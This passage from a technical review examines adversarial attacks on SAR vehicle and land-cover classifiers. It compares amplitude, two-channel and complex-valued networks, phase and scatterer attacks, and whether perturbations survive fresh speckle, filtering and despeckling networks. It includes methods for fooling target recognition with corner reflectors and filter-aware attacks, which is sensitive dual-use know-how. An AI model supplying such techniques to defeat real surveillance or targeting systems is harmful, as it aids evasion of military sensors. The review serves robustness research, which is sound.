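| Classifier | Same rotation of all pixels | Phase attack on focused pixels | Amplitude change to focused pixels | Uneven phase changes in the echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | None | None | Possible | Possible |
| Two-channel | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Complex-valued with CReLU | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
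| Complex first layer, then modulus | None | Possible | Possible | Possible |

An amplitude classifier is immune to attacks that change only phase, but it is still vulnerable to changes in amplitude, which gave ordinary pixel attacks and simulated scatterers their high white-box success rates.

### Why designers keep the phase

Until 2017, deep learning software lacked standard components for complex numbers. *Deep Complex Networks* (Trabelsi, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2017) supplied them, including complex versions of batch normalisation and weight initialisation. It cited earlier work suggesting that complex numbers could give a network a richer representation and make memory retrieval more resistant to noise. Its complex-valued networks were competitive with real-valued ones on images, music and speech.

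Ship recognition results give some support for keeping the phase. On ship images from the Gaofen-3 satellite, *CVGG-Net* reached 79.57% accuracy, compared with 75.57% for a real-valued ResNet18 and 75.01% for VGG16. On OpenSARship, a Sentinel-1 dataset, the three scored 71.07%, 70.75% and 70.05%. Each figure is an average of ten runs. The lead over ResNet18 is about 22 of 559 test images on the first dataset and only about 2 of 641 on the second.

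A smaller network gives a closer comparison because its real and complex versions have the same five blocks. The complex version scored 4.45 points higher on the Gaofen-3 images and 1.16 points higher on OpenSARship. If the real version received only amplitudes, as is usual, this gain combines the effect of having the phase with the effect of complex arithmetic. Testing a real version that receives the complex image as two channels would separate the two effects.

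Real and complex versions of the same designs score almost the same on MSTAR, where there is little room for improvement. Most of the complex versions that Li and colleagues tested had about twice as many parameters as the real ones. For example, the complex AlexNet has 122.4 million parameters and the real one has 61.2 million.

Their own network, EMWaveNet, treats the complex image as a wave field and calculates how the wave would travel through a series of thin layers. Each layer changes the wave's amplitude and phase at every point by amounts learned in training. At the end, the network measures the energy in ten regions, one per vehicle class, and picks the class whose region has the most. It reached 99.58% accuracy with 1.31 million parameters.

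### Resistance to noise and resistance to attack

EMWaveNet's advantage appears when the images are degraded. Li and colleagues added radar images of forest to the complex-valued vehicle images and measured accuracy at different signal-to-noise ratios. At 0 dB, the forest contributes as much energy as the vehicle image. All the networks in this table are complex-valued.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Forest at 10 dB | Forest at 0 dB |
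|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.64% | 95.67% | 43.22% |
| VGG19 | 99.82% | 84.09% | 21.34% |
| ResNet18 | 99.58% | 60.94% | 24.05% |
| ResNeXt50 | 99.64% | 75.17% | 30.05% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.28% | 80.22% | 31.01% |
| EMWaveNet | 99.58% | 95.84% | 66.56% |

The six complex-valued networks score nearly the same on clean images, but at 10 dB their scores differ by as much as 35 points. Complex arithmetic alone evidently does not protect a classifier from clutter. The table includes no real-valued networks, so it cannot show whether complex-valued ones do better.

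In another experiment, Li and colleagues added the complex images of two vehicles together and tested whether EMWaveNet and the real and complex versions of five other network designs could recognise both vehicles. The real AlexNet succeeded 15.56% of the time and the complex one 31.15%. Both versions of the other four designs scored 2.22%. EMWaveNet scored 100%, which Li and colleagues partly credit to its linearity, which allows the waves from the two vehicles to pass through the layers independently.

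None of these experiments involves an attacker, and a classifier that copes with random noise may still fail against a much weaker adversarial perturbation. Suppose the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up responds linearly to small changes, with equal sensitivity at each of the 7,744 pixels of an 88 × 88 image. If every pixel changes by the same modulus in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically shifts by about 62 times the largest effect one pixel can have. An attacker who aligns every change with the gradient shifts it by 7,744 times that effect. Random noise would need 124 times the amplitude, or 42 dB more power, to shift the gap as far.

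For EMWaveNet, one could calculate a guaranteed level of resistance, because everything before the final energy measurement is linear. Let s_c be the energy in the region of the predicted class c, and κ_c the largest factor by which the layers can stretch a perturbation on its way to that region. A perturbation δ cannot change the prediction as long as

√s_c − √s_k > (κ_c + κ_k) ‖δ‖₂

for every other class k. The factors follow directly from the trained layers. Li and colleagues report no such bound and no adversarial test, so it is unclear whether the network's tolerance of clutter comes with a useful guarantee. *Perturbing the Phase* describes a related bound by Neacşu and colleagues for complex-valued networks, but their method relies on nonnegative networks, which suit only shallow designs.

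### The 2026 comparison

The experiments in *Perturbing the Phase* on Sentinel-1 images and prostate scans are also the most direct test so far of real against complex networks. With the unrestricted attacks, the results were:

| Data and design | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1, ResNet | Complex more robust | Complex more robust |
| Sentinel-1, ConvNeXt | Complex more robust | Complex more robust |
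| Prostate, ResNet | Complex more robust | Complex more robust |
| Prostate, ConvNeXt | Real much more robust at almost every budget | About equal |

On the Sentinel-1 data with ordinary training, both complex and real networks began to lose accuracy at ε = 0.005, but the real ones lost it faster. On the prostate data, adversarial training helped the complex networks more. Yeats and colleagues had similarly found that, on ordinary real-valued images, a training penalty on large gradients was more effective in complex networks than in real ones. Complex networks may therefore gain more from defensive training, but the prostate ConvNeXt shows that they are not reliably more robust without it. Eilers and colleagues are inconsistent about the number of exceptions, as their discussion first mentions only one case in which the real network did better, then refers to two.

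The complex-valued networks' advantage on Sentinel-1 also depends on the attack. If the accuracy of both kinds of network fell to 0 under the multi-step phase attacks, the complex ones have no advantage at budgets of 0.01 or more. The gap in the table would then describe how well the networks withstand a search that is known to miss strong perturbations, and a network can look robust to that search merely because its gradients are harder to follow. This argument holds only if the phase attacks kept to their total budget, which is not certain.

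Dividing each network's score under attack by its clean score, as the study does, can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one network scores 0.60 on clean data and keeps 80% of that under attack, while another scores 0.90 and keeps 60%. The first looks more robust by this measure, but the second has the higher score under attack, 0.54 against 0.48.

The number of trained networks matters as well. *Phase-Aware Deep Learning with Complex-Valued CNNs for Audio Signal Applications* (2025) warns that complex-valued networks are significantly more sensitive to their initial weights than real ones. Eilers and colleagues sensibly derived the starting weights of their complex networks from real ones, but they describe only one real and one complex network for each combination of design and data. Repeating the training from several sets of starting weights would show whether the reversal on the prostate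 ConvNeXt is due to the design or to chance in one run.

A more basic limitation for a designer choosing between an amplitude classifier and a complex-valued one is that the study probably does not compare the two. It does not state the input format of its real-valued networks, but they evidently received the phase, so they were probably two-channel classifiers. An amplitude classifier would have kept a normalised score of 1 under every phase attack in the study, but nobody knows how it would have compared under the other attacks.

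The SAR images also differ from those used in target recognition. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists seven classes in the Sentinel-1 set: agricultural fields, forest and woodlands, high-density urban areas, low-density urban areas, high-rise buildings, industrial regions and water. Confusing the two densities of urban area is a less striking failure than mistaking a tank for a truck. A network can recognise several of these classes from texture across the whole patch, so an attacker can usefully perturb every pixel. A vehicle classifier should depend mainly on the positions of a few bright points, whose phase a small ε can change only slightly. A phase attack could therefore be much weaker on MSTAR, unless the classifier relies on the background.

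### Attacks on complex-valued target classifiers

Zhang and Xiong set out to attack complex-valued SAR target classifiers because existing methods applied only to real-valued convolutional networks. Their generator is a complex-valued residual network. They use a pre-trained complex-valued network as the discriminator, which in an ordinary generative adversarial network learns to tell generated images from genuine ones. For transfer attacks, they use surrogate models.

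The success rates given earlier, 87.841% for any wrong class and 76.338% for a chosen one, show that complex arithmetic does not make a target classifier safe. The second rate is plausibly lower because forcing one particular label is harder than forcing any wrong one. A gradient search under the same limits might succeed more often, because it can adapt to each image, whereas a generator must produce all its perturbations with one set of weights.

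These rates cannot show whether complex-valued classifiers resist attack better than amplitude classifiers. That would require the success rate against an amplitude classifier at the same budget, on the same scenes and with an equally strong attack. The rates reported by Wan and colleagues or Peng and colleagues cannot be used for this comparison because they were measured on different networks and under different limits on the attack.

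Recent work on MSTAR has mostly used grey-scale inputs. *SRAW-Attack*, for example, warps a real-valued image. Applying the same warp to a complex image would mix neighbouring pixels with different phases during interpolation, which could darken them through interference. If the attacker warps only the amplitudes and keeps the original phases, the amplitudes stay as intended but no longer match the phase pattern around them. An amplitude classifier would be exposed to both versions, while a complex-valued one might also react to the mismatch.

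### A fair comparison

No published study appears to have attacked all three designs on the same complex vehicle images. The existing MSTAR data would allow such a test. The experimenter would focus, crop and scale each complex image once, then give the amplitudes to one network, the real and imaginary parts to another and the complex pixels to a third. The networks should have similar layers and similar numbers of parameters, since the complex versions in Li and colleagues' work had up to twice as many parameters. Training each design several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

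The complex-valued and amplitude classifiers should have the same clean accuracy, so that their accuracies under attack can be compared without dividing by the clean score. This is easy to arrange on MSTAR, where most designs score close to 99%. With the usual 2,425 test images, an accuracy near 50% under attack has a sampling error of about ±2 percentage points. With the 547 images that Li and colleagues used, the error would be about ±4 points.

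Attacks on all three classifiers should have the same limit, a disc of radius ε around each complex pixel value. For the amplitude classifier, this is equivalent to limiting the change in amplitude to ε. For the other two, the experimenter should run phase-only, magnitude-only and unrestricted attacks, start some unrestricted searches from the best restricted result, and count an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds. Otherwise a classifier could appear robust only because one algorithm handled its gradients badly. A gradient-free search, such as differential evolution, would be a useful check.

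An additional test that takes little compute would be to rotate the phase of every pixel in each test image by the same angle, in steps around the full circle. This corresponds to moving the scene by less than a wavelength, so any error it causes is a defect in the classifier. The amplitude classifier passes automatically because it discards phase. A two-channel network or one with CReLU might not pass unless its training images included such rotations.

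Even if the amplitude classifier resisted attack better, phase would not necessarily make a classifier weaker, because a two-channel or complex-valued network could learn to compute amplitudes in its first layers and ignore phase. Ordinary training does not favor this solution if phase happens to correlate, even slightly, with the labels in the training images, but adversarial training with phase attacks would. The experimenter should therefore compare the three designs before and after adversarial training, and check whether the networks that receive phase are still more accurate on clean images or more resistant to clutter once they have learned to withstand phase changes.

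The same test should include perturbations that enter the echoes before focusing. The amplitude classifier is no longer exactly immune to phase attacks in this case, and an attacker can affect all three designs without access to the stored file. A designer worried only about edited files could choose an amplitude classifier for MSTAR-like vehicle recognition now, since it removes phase attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. No published result favours any of the three designs against a jammer.

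## Whether perturbations survive fresh speckle, filtering and reprocessing

An attacker who uses a jammer or a reflector has to choose the perturbation before the radar records the image, whereas an intruder who edits a stored file can fit it to the exact speckle in the finished image. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) describes such an intrusion as hardly feasible in practice, but most published success rates are for an attacker who can do it.

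How much survival matters therefore depends on how the budget is defined. Pixel norms and phase attacks usually apply to one stored array, whose speckle never changes. A scattering-based limit applies to the scene itself. Each sufficiently different radar pass images that scene with new speckle, and the resulting data go through the whole processing chain. Under a speckle-based limit, new speckle counts as harmless, so the limit suits attacks that still work after the speckle has changed.

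### Success on one image and success on average

Let h(w, n) equal 1 if the change w makes the classifier err when the speckle pattern is n, and 0 otherwise. Success on one image is a single value of h. For a change to the scene, the relevant measure is the average over speckle patterns:

S(w) = E_n[h(w, n)]

An attacker at the scene needs one w that works for most patterns, while an intruder can choose a new w for every file. If both may choose from the same set of changes, then

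max_w E_n[h(w, n)] ≤ E_n[max_w h(w, n)]

with the attacker at the scene on the left and the intruder on the right. The gap between the two sides is the advantage of seeing the speckle first.

That advantage can be very large. Suppose a search tries 100 arrangements of reflectors, each of which fools the classifier on 5% of speckle patterns, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works on a given image is 99.4%, but the arrangement selected works on only 5% of new patterns. Real arrangements are not independent, so this example exaggerates the gap. Still, the scattering-model-guided attack of 2022 starts from 100 candidates for each image and is scored on that same image, so its success rates lean towards the chance that at least one candidate works there, rather than the chance that the selected one works on new speckle.

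A tester can estimate S(w) by simulating new speckle many times, each time passing it through the same processor as the image. With 100 draws and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The tester should also run every draw without the attack. *SRAW-Attack* uses the term "negative robustness" for networks that seem robust only because they rely too heavily on the background, and such a network might fail on some new backgrounds even without an attack.

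A pixelwise perturbation can survive new speckle because the speckle's random effects on the classifier's score mostly cancel across pixels. On 7,744 equally sensitive background pixels with a mean amplitude of 0.05, a new speckle pattern shifts the score by about 3.3 units, ignoring correlation between pixels, while a perturbation of 0.06 aligned with the gradient shifts it by 465 units. If the gradient kept the same sign under the new speckle at only 60% of pixels, the old perturbation would still shift the score by 93 units.

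Real networks are not linear, but the example shows that a tester should measure how much the gradient changes with the speckle. This change is the main reason a fixed pixel pattern would fail on the next image, and the strength of the speckle matters much less.

### What processing does to each kind of change

Two kinds of averaging treat phase very differently. Take two neighbouring complex pixels of amplitude 3 and 4. The average of their intensities is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, whatever their phases. Coherent averaging adds the complex values before taking the intensity:

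| Phase difference | Average of intensities | Intensity of the complex average |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 12.5 | 12.25 |
| 90° | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 180° | 12.5 | 0.25 |

Multilook software that averages the intensities of neighbouring pixels removes a phase attack completely, because intensity does not depend on phase. Other processors divide the spectrum of the complex image into parts, make a coarser image from each part and average the intensities of those images. Each pixel in a coarser image is a coherent sum over neighbouring pixels of the original, so a phase attack on the stored file changes the result.

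Intensity averaging also removes much of a pixelwise amplitude attack. If an attack alternately adds and subtracts 0.06 across four pixels of amplitude 0.5, the amplitude after averaging is 0.504, so only 6% of the change remains. A scatterer is harder to average away because the radar's response spreads it over several pixels. With MSTAR's processing, averaging a 2 × 2 block that contains the peak leaves 71% of the peak's amplitude. The vehicle's own bright points shrink by a similar factor, so the scatterer keeps about the same strength relative to them.

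A Gaussian filter with a 3 × 3 kernel and a standard deviation of one pixel leaves 65% of the scatterer's peak, 20% of an isolated changed pixel and about 1% of a checkerboard pattern.

A 3 × 3 median filter also leaves 65% of the scatterer, because the median of the nine values belongs to a neighbouring pixel, but it deletes an isolated bright pixel entirely. When small changes are spread over every pixel, the filter outputs the value of one of the nine pixels, usually not the centre one, including that pixel's perturbation. The perturbation keeps its size but moves, so it no longer lines up with the gradient.

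On uniform ground, the Lee filter averages the perturbation along with the speckle, but it lets through a scatterer or a small pixelwise change on the vehicle's bright points.

Rescaling by the brightest pixel does not change relative sizes unless the attack creates a new maximum. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a scatterer of amplitude 0.18 added to the brightest part of a target. Clipping the combined amplitude at 1 removes most of the scatterer, while dividing by the new maximum can darken the rest of the image by up to 15%.

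Rounding to 8 bits can erase a perturbation or strengthen it. In an image stored in whole grey levels, a change of 0.4 levels disappears, but one of 0.8 becomes a full level. For complex data scaled from −1 to 1, with 8 bits each for the real and imaginary parts, the step is about 0.008. A pixel of amplitude 0.005 then becomes either zero or a value on the real or imaginary axis. This destroys the phase of dark pixels, where a phase attack has most freedom. At 16 bits the effect is negligible.

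| Step | Small change to every pixel | Scatterer | Phase-only change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging intensities, 2 × 2 | Alternating signs mostly cancel | 71% of peak amplitude remains | Removed |
| Gaussian filter on amplitudes | Independent signs fall to 35% | 65% of peak remains | Removed by detection |
| Median filter on amplitudes | Moves to other pixels | 65% of peak remains | Removed by detection |
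| Lee filter on amplitudes | Averaged on ground, kept on bright points | Mostly kept | Removed by detection |
| Division by the brightest pixel | Relative size kept | Relative size kept, unless it is the new maximum | No effect |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Lost or enlarged | Little effect | Lost in the darkest pixels |

Reprocessing a complex image can also act as a filter. Transforming an MSTAR image to the frequency domain and clearing everything outside the processed band removes 56% of the energy of a change made independently at each pixel, but leaves a scatterer intact. It also converts part of any remaining phase attack into amplitude changes, which reach an amplitude classifier.

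### The noise and filter tests of 2022

Peng and colleagues tested how well their adversarial scatterers and several pixel attacks withstood three kinds of later processing: added white noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel, or a median filter. The success rates below are percentages averaged over eight networks.

| Attack | How its size was set | Untouched | Noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
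|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scatterer | Up to the brightest point | 53.7 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| PGD, capped change per pixel | Scatterer's mean change | 42.4 | 30.2 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| PGD, few pixels | Pixels holding 99% of the scatterer's energy | 65.6 | 64.9 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| Speckle-variant | Scatterer's Euclidean length | 80.0 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepFool | Smallest change that works | 96.1 | 30.5 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

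With three scatterers, the success rate fell from 87.2% to 86.8% under noise, 70.4% under the Gaussian filter and 62.7% under the median filter. The Carlini and Wagner attack fell from 99.8% to 19.3%, 0.2% and 1.1%, respectively. Like DeepFool, it stops at the smallest change that works, so its images lie just across the boundary between two classes, where a slight disturbance can push them back.

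The single scatterer had about 100 times the energy of the PGD perturbation. PGD was capped at 0.82 grey levels on the 88 × 88 images, which limits its Euclidean length to 0.28, while the matched length for the scatterer was 2.87. The added noise had about ten times PGD's energy and a tenth of the scatterer's. PGD still kept 71% of its success under this noise, which is another case of random changes cancelling.

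The speckle-variant attack is the fairest comparison with the scatterer because their perturbations had the same Euclidean length. It survived filtering better, keeping 96% of its success under the Gaussian filter and 87% under the median filter, compared with 80% and 75% for the scatterer. Its printed formula smooths the gradient with a broad Gaussian kernel and confines it to the vehicle and its shadow, but never redraws the speckle. Energy and smoothness therefore seem to explain survival better than physical plausibility does. Energy alone is not enough, though, because the median filter wiped out the PGD attack limited to a few pixels, which could change each of those pixels by any amount.

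Image size adds another imbalance. Seven of the eight networks take images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. The pixel attacks worked directly on these enlarged images and could use detail finer than a radar pixel, while the scatterers came from the original 88 × 88 grid. Shrinking the images to 88 × 88 and enlarging them again cut capped PGD from 42.4% to 3.8% without any filter, but could not affect the scatterers. Because of the enlargement, a Gaussian of one enlarged pixel also covers only 0.4 of a radar pixel, so it blurs a scatterer only mildly. Running every attack on the original grid with equal energy would remove both problems.

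The filters themselves caused almost no errors on these images. After median filtering, only 0.1% of the images attacked with Sparse-RS, another method that changes few pixels, were still misclassified. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) warns that aggressive filtering erodes the edges and structure that recognition needs. These tests were a much easier case, with a light filter applied to MSTAR images that every network had already classified correctly.

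The test used additive rather than multiplicative noise, and each image kept its original speckle. On ground with a mean amplitude of 0.05, the added noise has about a fourteenth of the energy of the difference between two independent speckle patterns. On ground with a mean amplitude of 0.2, it has less than a two-hundredth. The tests give decent evidence that strong, smooth perturbations survive light filtering of a stored image, but almost no evidence about whether they survive a second radar pass.

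### Repeated images of the same scene

The nearest thing to a test over many acquisitions comes from Lemeire and colleagues, who choose one arrangement of corner reflectors for all viewing angles. Their search maximises the classifier's loss averaged over N observations:

max_Θ (1/N) Σₙ J(F(Oₙ(scene) + Oₙ(reflectors Θ)), y)

Here Oₙ is the imaging process at the nth pair of viewing angles, and Θ holds the reflectors' positions and orientations. The clean images are measured MSTAR data. The method simulates the reflectors' echoes, then demodulates and focuses them before adding them to the clean images during the search. Each reflector gives a strong return over about 90° of azimuth, so the method points them in evenly spaced directions, and four can cover the full circle.

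An attacker with full access to AConvNet succeeded 69.1% of the time using four reflectors in a fixed arrangement. In the 2022 study, three scatterers chosen separately for each image fooled the same type of network 91.9% of the time. The lower rate for the fixed arrangement is consistent with such arrangements being harder to find, but the two studies also model the reflectors differently.

Averaging over viewing angles changes both the speckle and the vehicle's own response at once. In the MSTAR test set, neighbouring views of the vehicles with the most complete angular coverage are about 1.3° apart, and each image spans 2.9° of viewing angle. Neighbouring views therefore share more than half of their angles and part of their speckle. Views 3° apart share neither, so a tester could use them to separate the effect of new speckle from that of a very different view of the vehicle.

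The best reflectors for surviving a filter can differ from the best ones for surviving another radar pass. Peng and colleagues found that attacks using extended scatterers succeeded 57.5% of the time on average, 35.1 percentage points more than those using localised ones, because extended scatterers alter more pixels. Their breadth should also help them survive filtering. But a long scatterer dims quickly as the viewing angle moves away from broadside. Corner reflectors have less effect on a single image but remain bright over a much wider range of angles.

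*SARATR-X-v2* (2026) redraws multiplicative noise, but to test training targets rather than attacks. It applies five noise patterns to each of 64 SAR images and measures how much the targets, which are the quantities a network learns to predict, change between patterns. Targets built from structural features changed substantially less than raw pixels. The strongest noise varied intensity by 25%, equivalent to about 16 looks, whereas single-look speckle varies it by 100%. An attack test could use the same procedure but would need much stronger noise.

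A limited literature search found no attack that had been tested on fresh speckle at a fixed viewing angle, and none that used real reflectors imaged on repeated passes.

### Despeckling networks as a target

A neural network that removes speckle has gradients of its own, so an attacker can aim at the filter instead of the classifier. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, introduced an attack of this kind called denoising-PGD. It looks for a small addition δ to a noisy image f that drives the filter's output as far as possible from the clean image u:

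max_δ ‖W(f + δ) − u‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where W is the denoising network. The attack leaves the distribution of the noise almost unchanged, so a check on noise statistics might miss it. *Exploring the Robustness of Deep Image Despeckling Models in an Adversarial Perspective* (2024), a conference study, applied it to SAR despeckling networks and examined how their methods of extracting features affect performance.

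Ran and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations on five despeckling networks, using photographs multiplied by simulated single-look Gamma noise. They built all the perturbations on a small version of SAR-CNN. The table gives image quality as PSNR.

| Network | Without attack (dB) | With attack (dB) | Loss (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR-CNN | 24.67 | 23.73 | 0.94 |
| AGSDNet | 25.64 | 24.15 | 1.49 |
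| SAR-RDCP | 23.36 | 22.31 | 1.05 |
| TB-SAR | 24.64 | 23.85 | 0.79 |
| Ran and colleagues' network | 25.78 | 24.19 | 1.59 |

These losses correspond to roughly 20% to 44% more squared error. The network designed for stability lost the most but still had the best result by a small margin. Ran and colleagues saw its advantage mainly in the visual results, where it suppressed the oscillations that the attack caused in other networks' output. It alternates small denoising blocks with steps of the heat equation, which smooths fine detail. At the usual setting, each step reduces the finest checkerboard pattern to 56% of its strength. Applying the heat equation only once, to SAR-CNN's output, blurred the image without removing the oscillations.

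Judged by PSNR alone, replacing the network with a traditional filter would degrade the results more than the attack does. MuLoG-BM3D scored 21.52 dB on the same photographs without any attack, below every network's score under attack.

PSNR, however, is a poor guide to how a vehicle classifier would label the filtered image. It averages error over the whole image, so a few false bright points hardly change it, but those points could resemble scattering centres. SAR-CNN produced unwanted white specks on real satellite images even without an attacker. Ran and colleagues did not run a vehicle classifier on the filtered images, so their tests show that the filter can fail but not how often its failure would change a label.

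Adversarial training helps a filter more against some attacks than others. SAR-CNN trained on denoising-PGD examples scored 25.23 dB against that attack but 23.23 dB against MI-FGSM. Without such training, the heat-equation network scored 24.19 dB and 24.04 dB respectively. Cheng and colleagues also report strong robustness for a diffusion-based filter on synthetic and real SAR images.

### An attacker who expects the filter

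The attacks in the 2022 tests were computed without the filters that were later applied. An attacker who knows the filter T can account for it by maximising J(F(T(x + δ)), y) instead of J(F(x + δ), y). A Gaussian filter is linear, so the gradient passes back through it. A median filter passes the gradient to the pixel that supplied the output. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, but the attacker can leave rounding out when computing the gradient and apply it when checking the result.

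A linear filter would still weaken such an attacker's perturbation. With a limit of ε on each pixel, the largest approximate increase in loss falls from ε‖g‖₁ to ε‖Tᵀg‖₁, where g is the gradient at the classifier's input, T is the filter's matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The filter removes most of this increase if the classifier reacts mostly to fine detail, but little of it if the classifier reacts to smooth patterns. The speckle-variant attack's 77.0% success after Gaussian filtering suggests the second case.

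The near-total failure of sparse attacks under the median filter is even less reassuring. One scatterer's budget on an 88 × 88 image was 50 pixels. The filter removes these pixels if they are isolated, because one outlier has little effect on the median of nine pixels. If they are placed together in a 5 × 10 block, they form a majority in the window around every pixel of the block except its four corners, so the attacker controls 46 pixels of the filtered image. A search that accounted for the filter would strongly favour such blocks.

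A defender could pick a filter at random for each image. The attacker would then need a perturbation that works for most of the likely filters, and would search for one by averaging the loss over them, much as an attacker at the scene has to average over speckle. This search is harder but can still succeed, especially with a strong reflector, which light filtering leaves largely intact. Before concluding that a filter protects the classifier, a defender should therefore attack the two together, with the filter's settings known to the attacker, and compare the result with an equally strong attack on the classifier alone.
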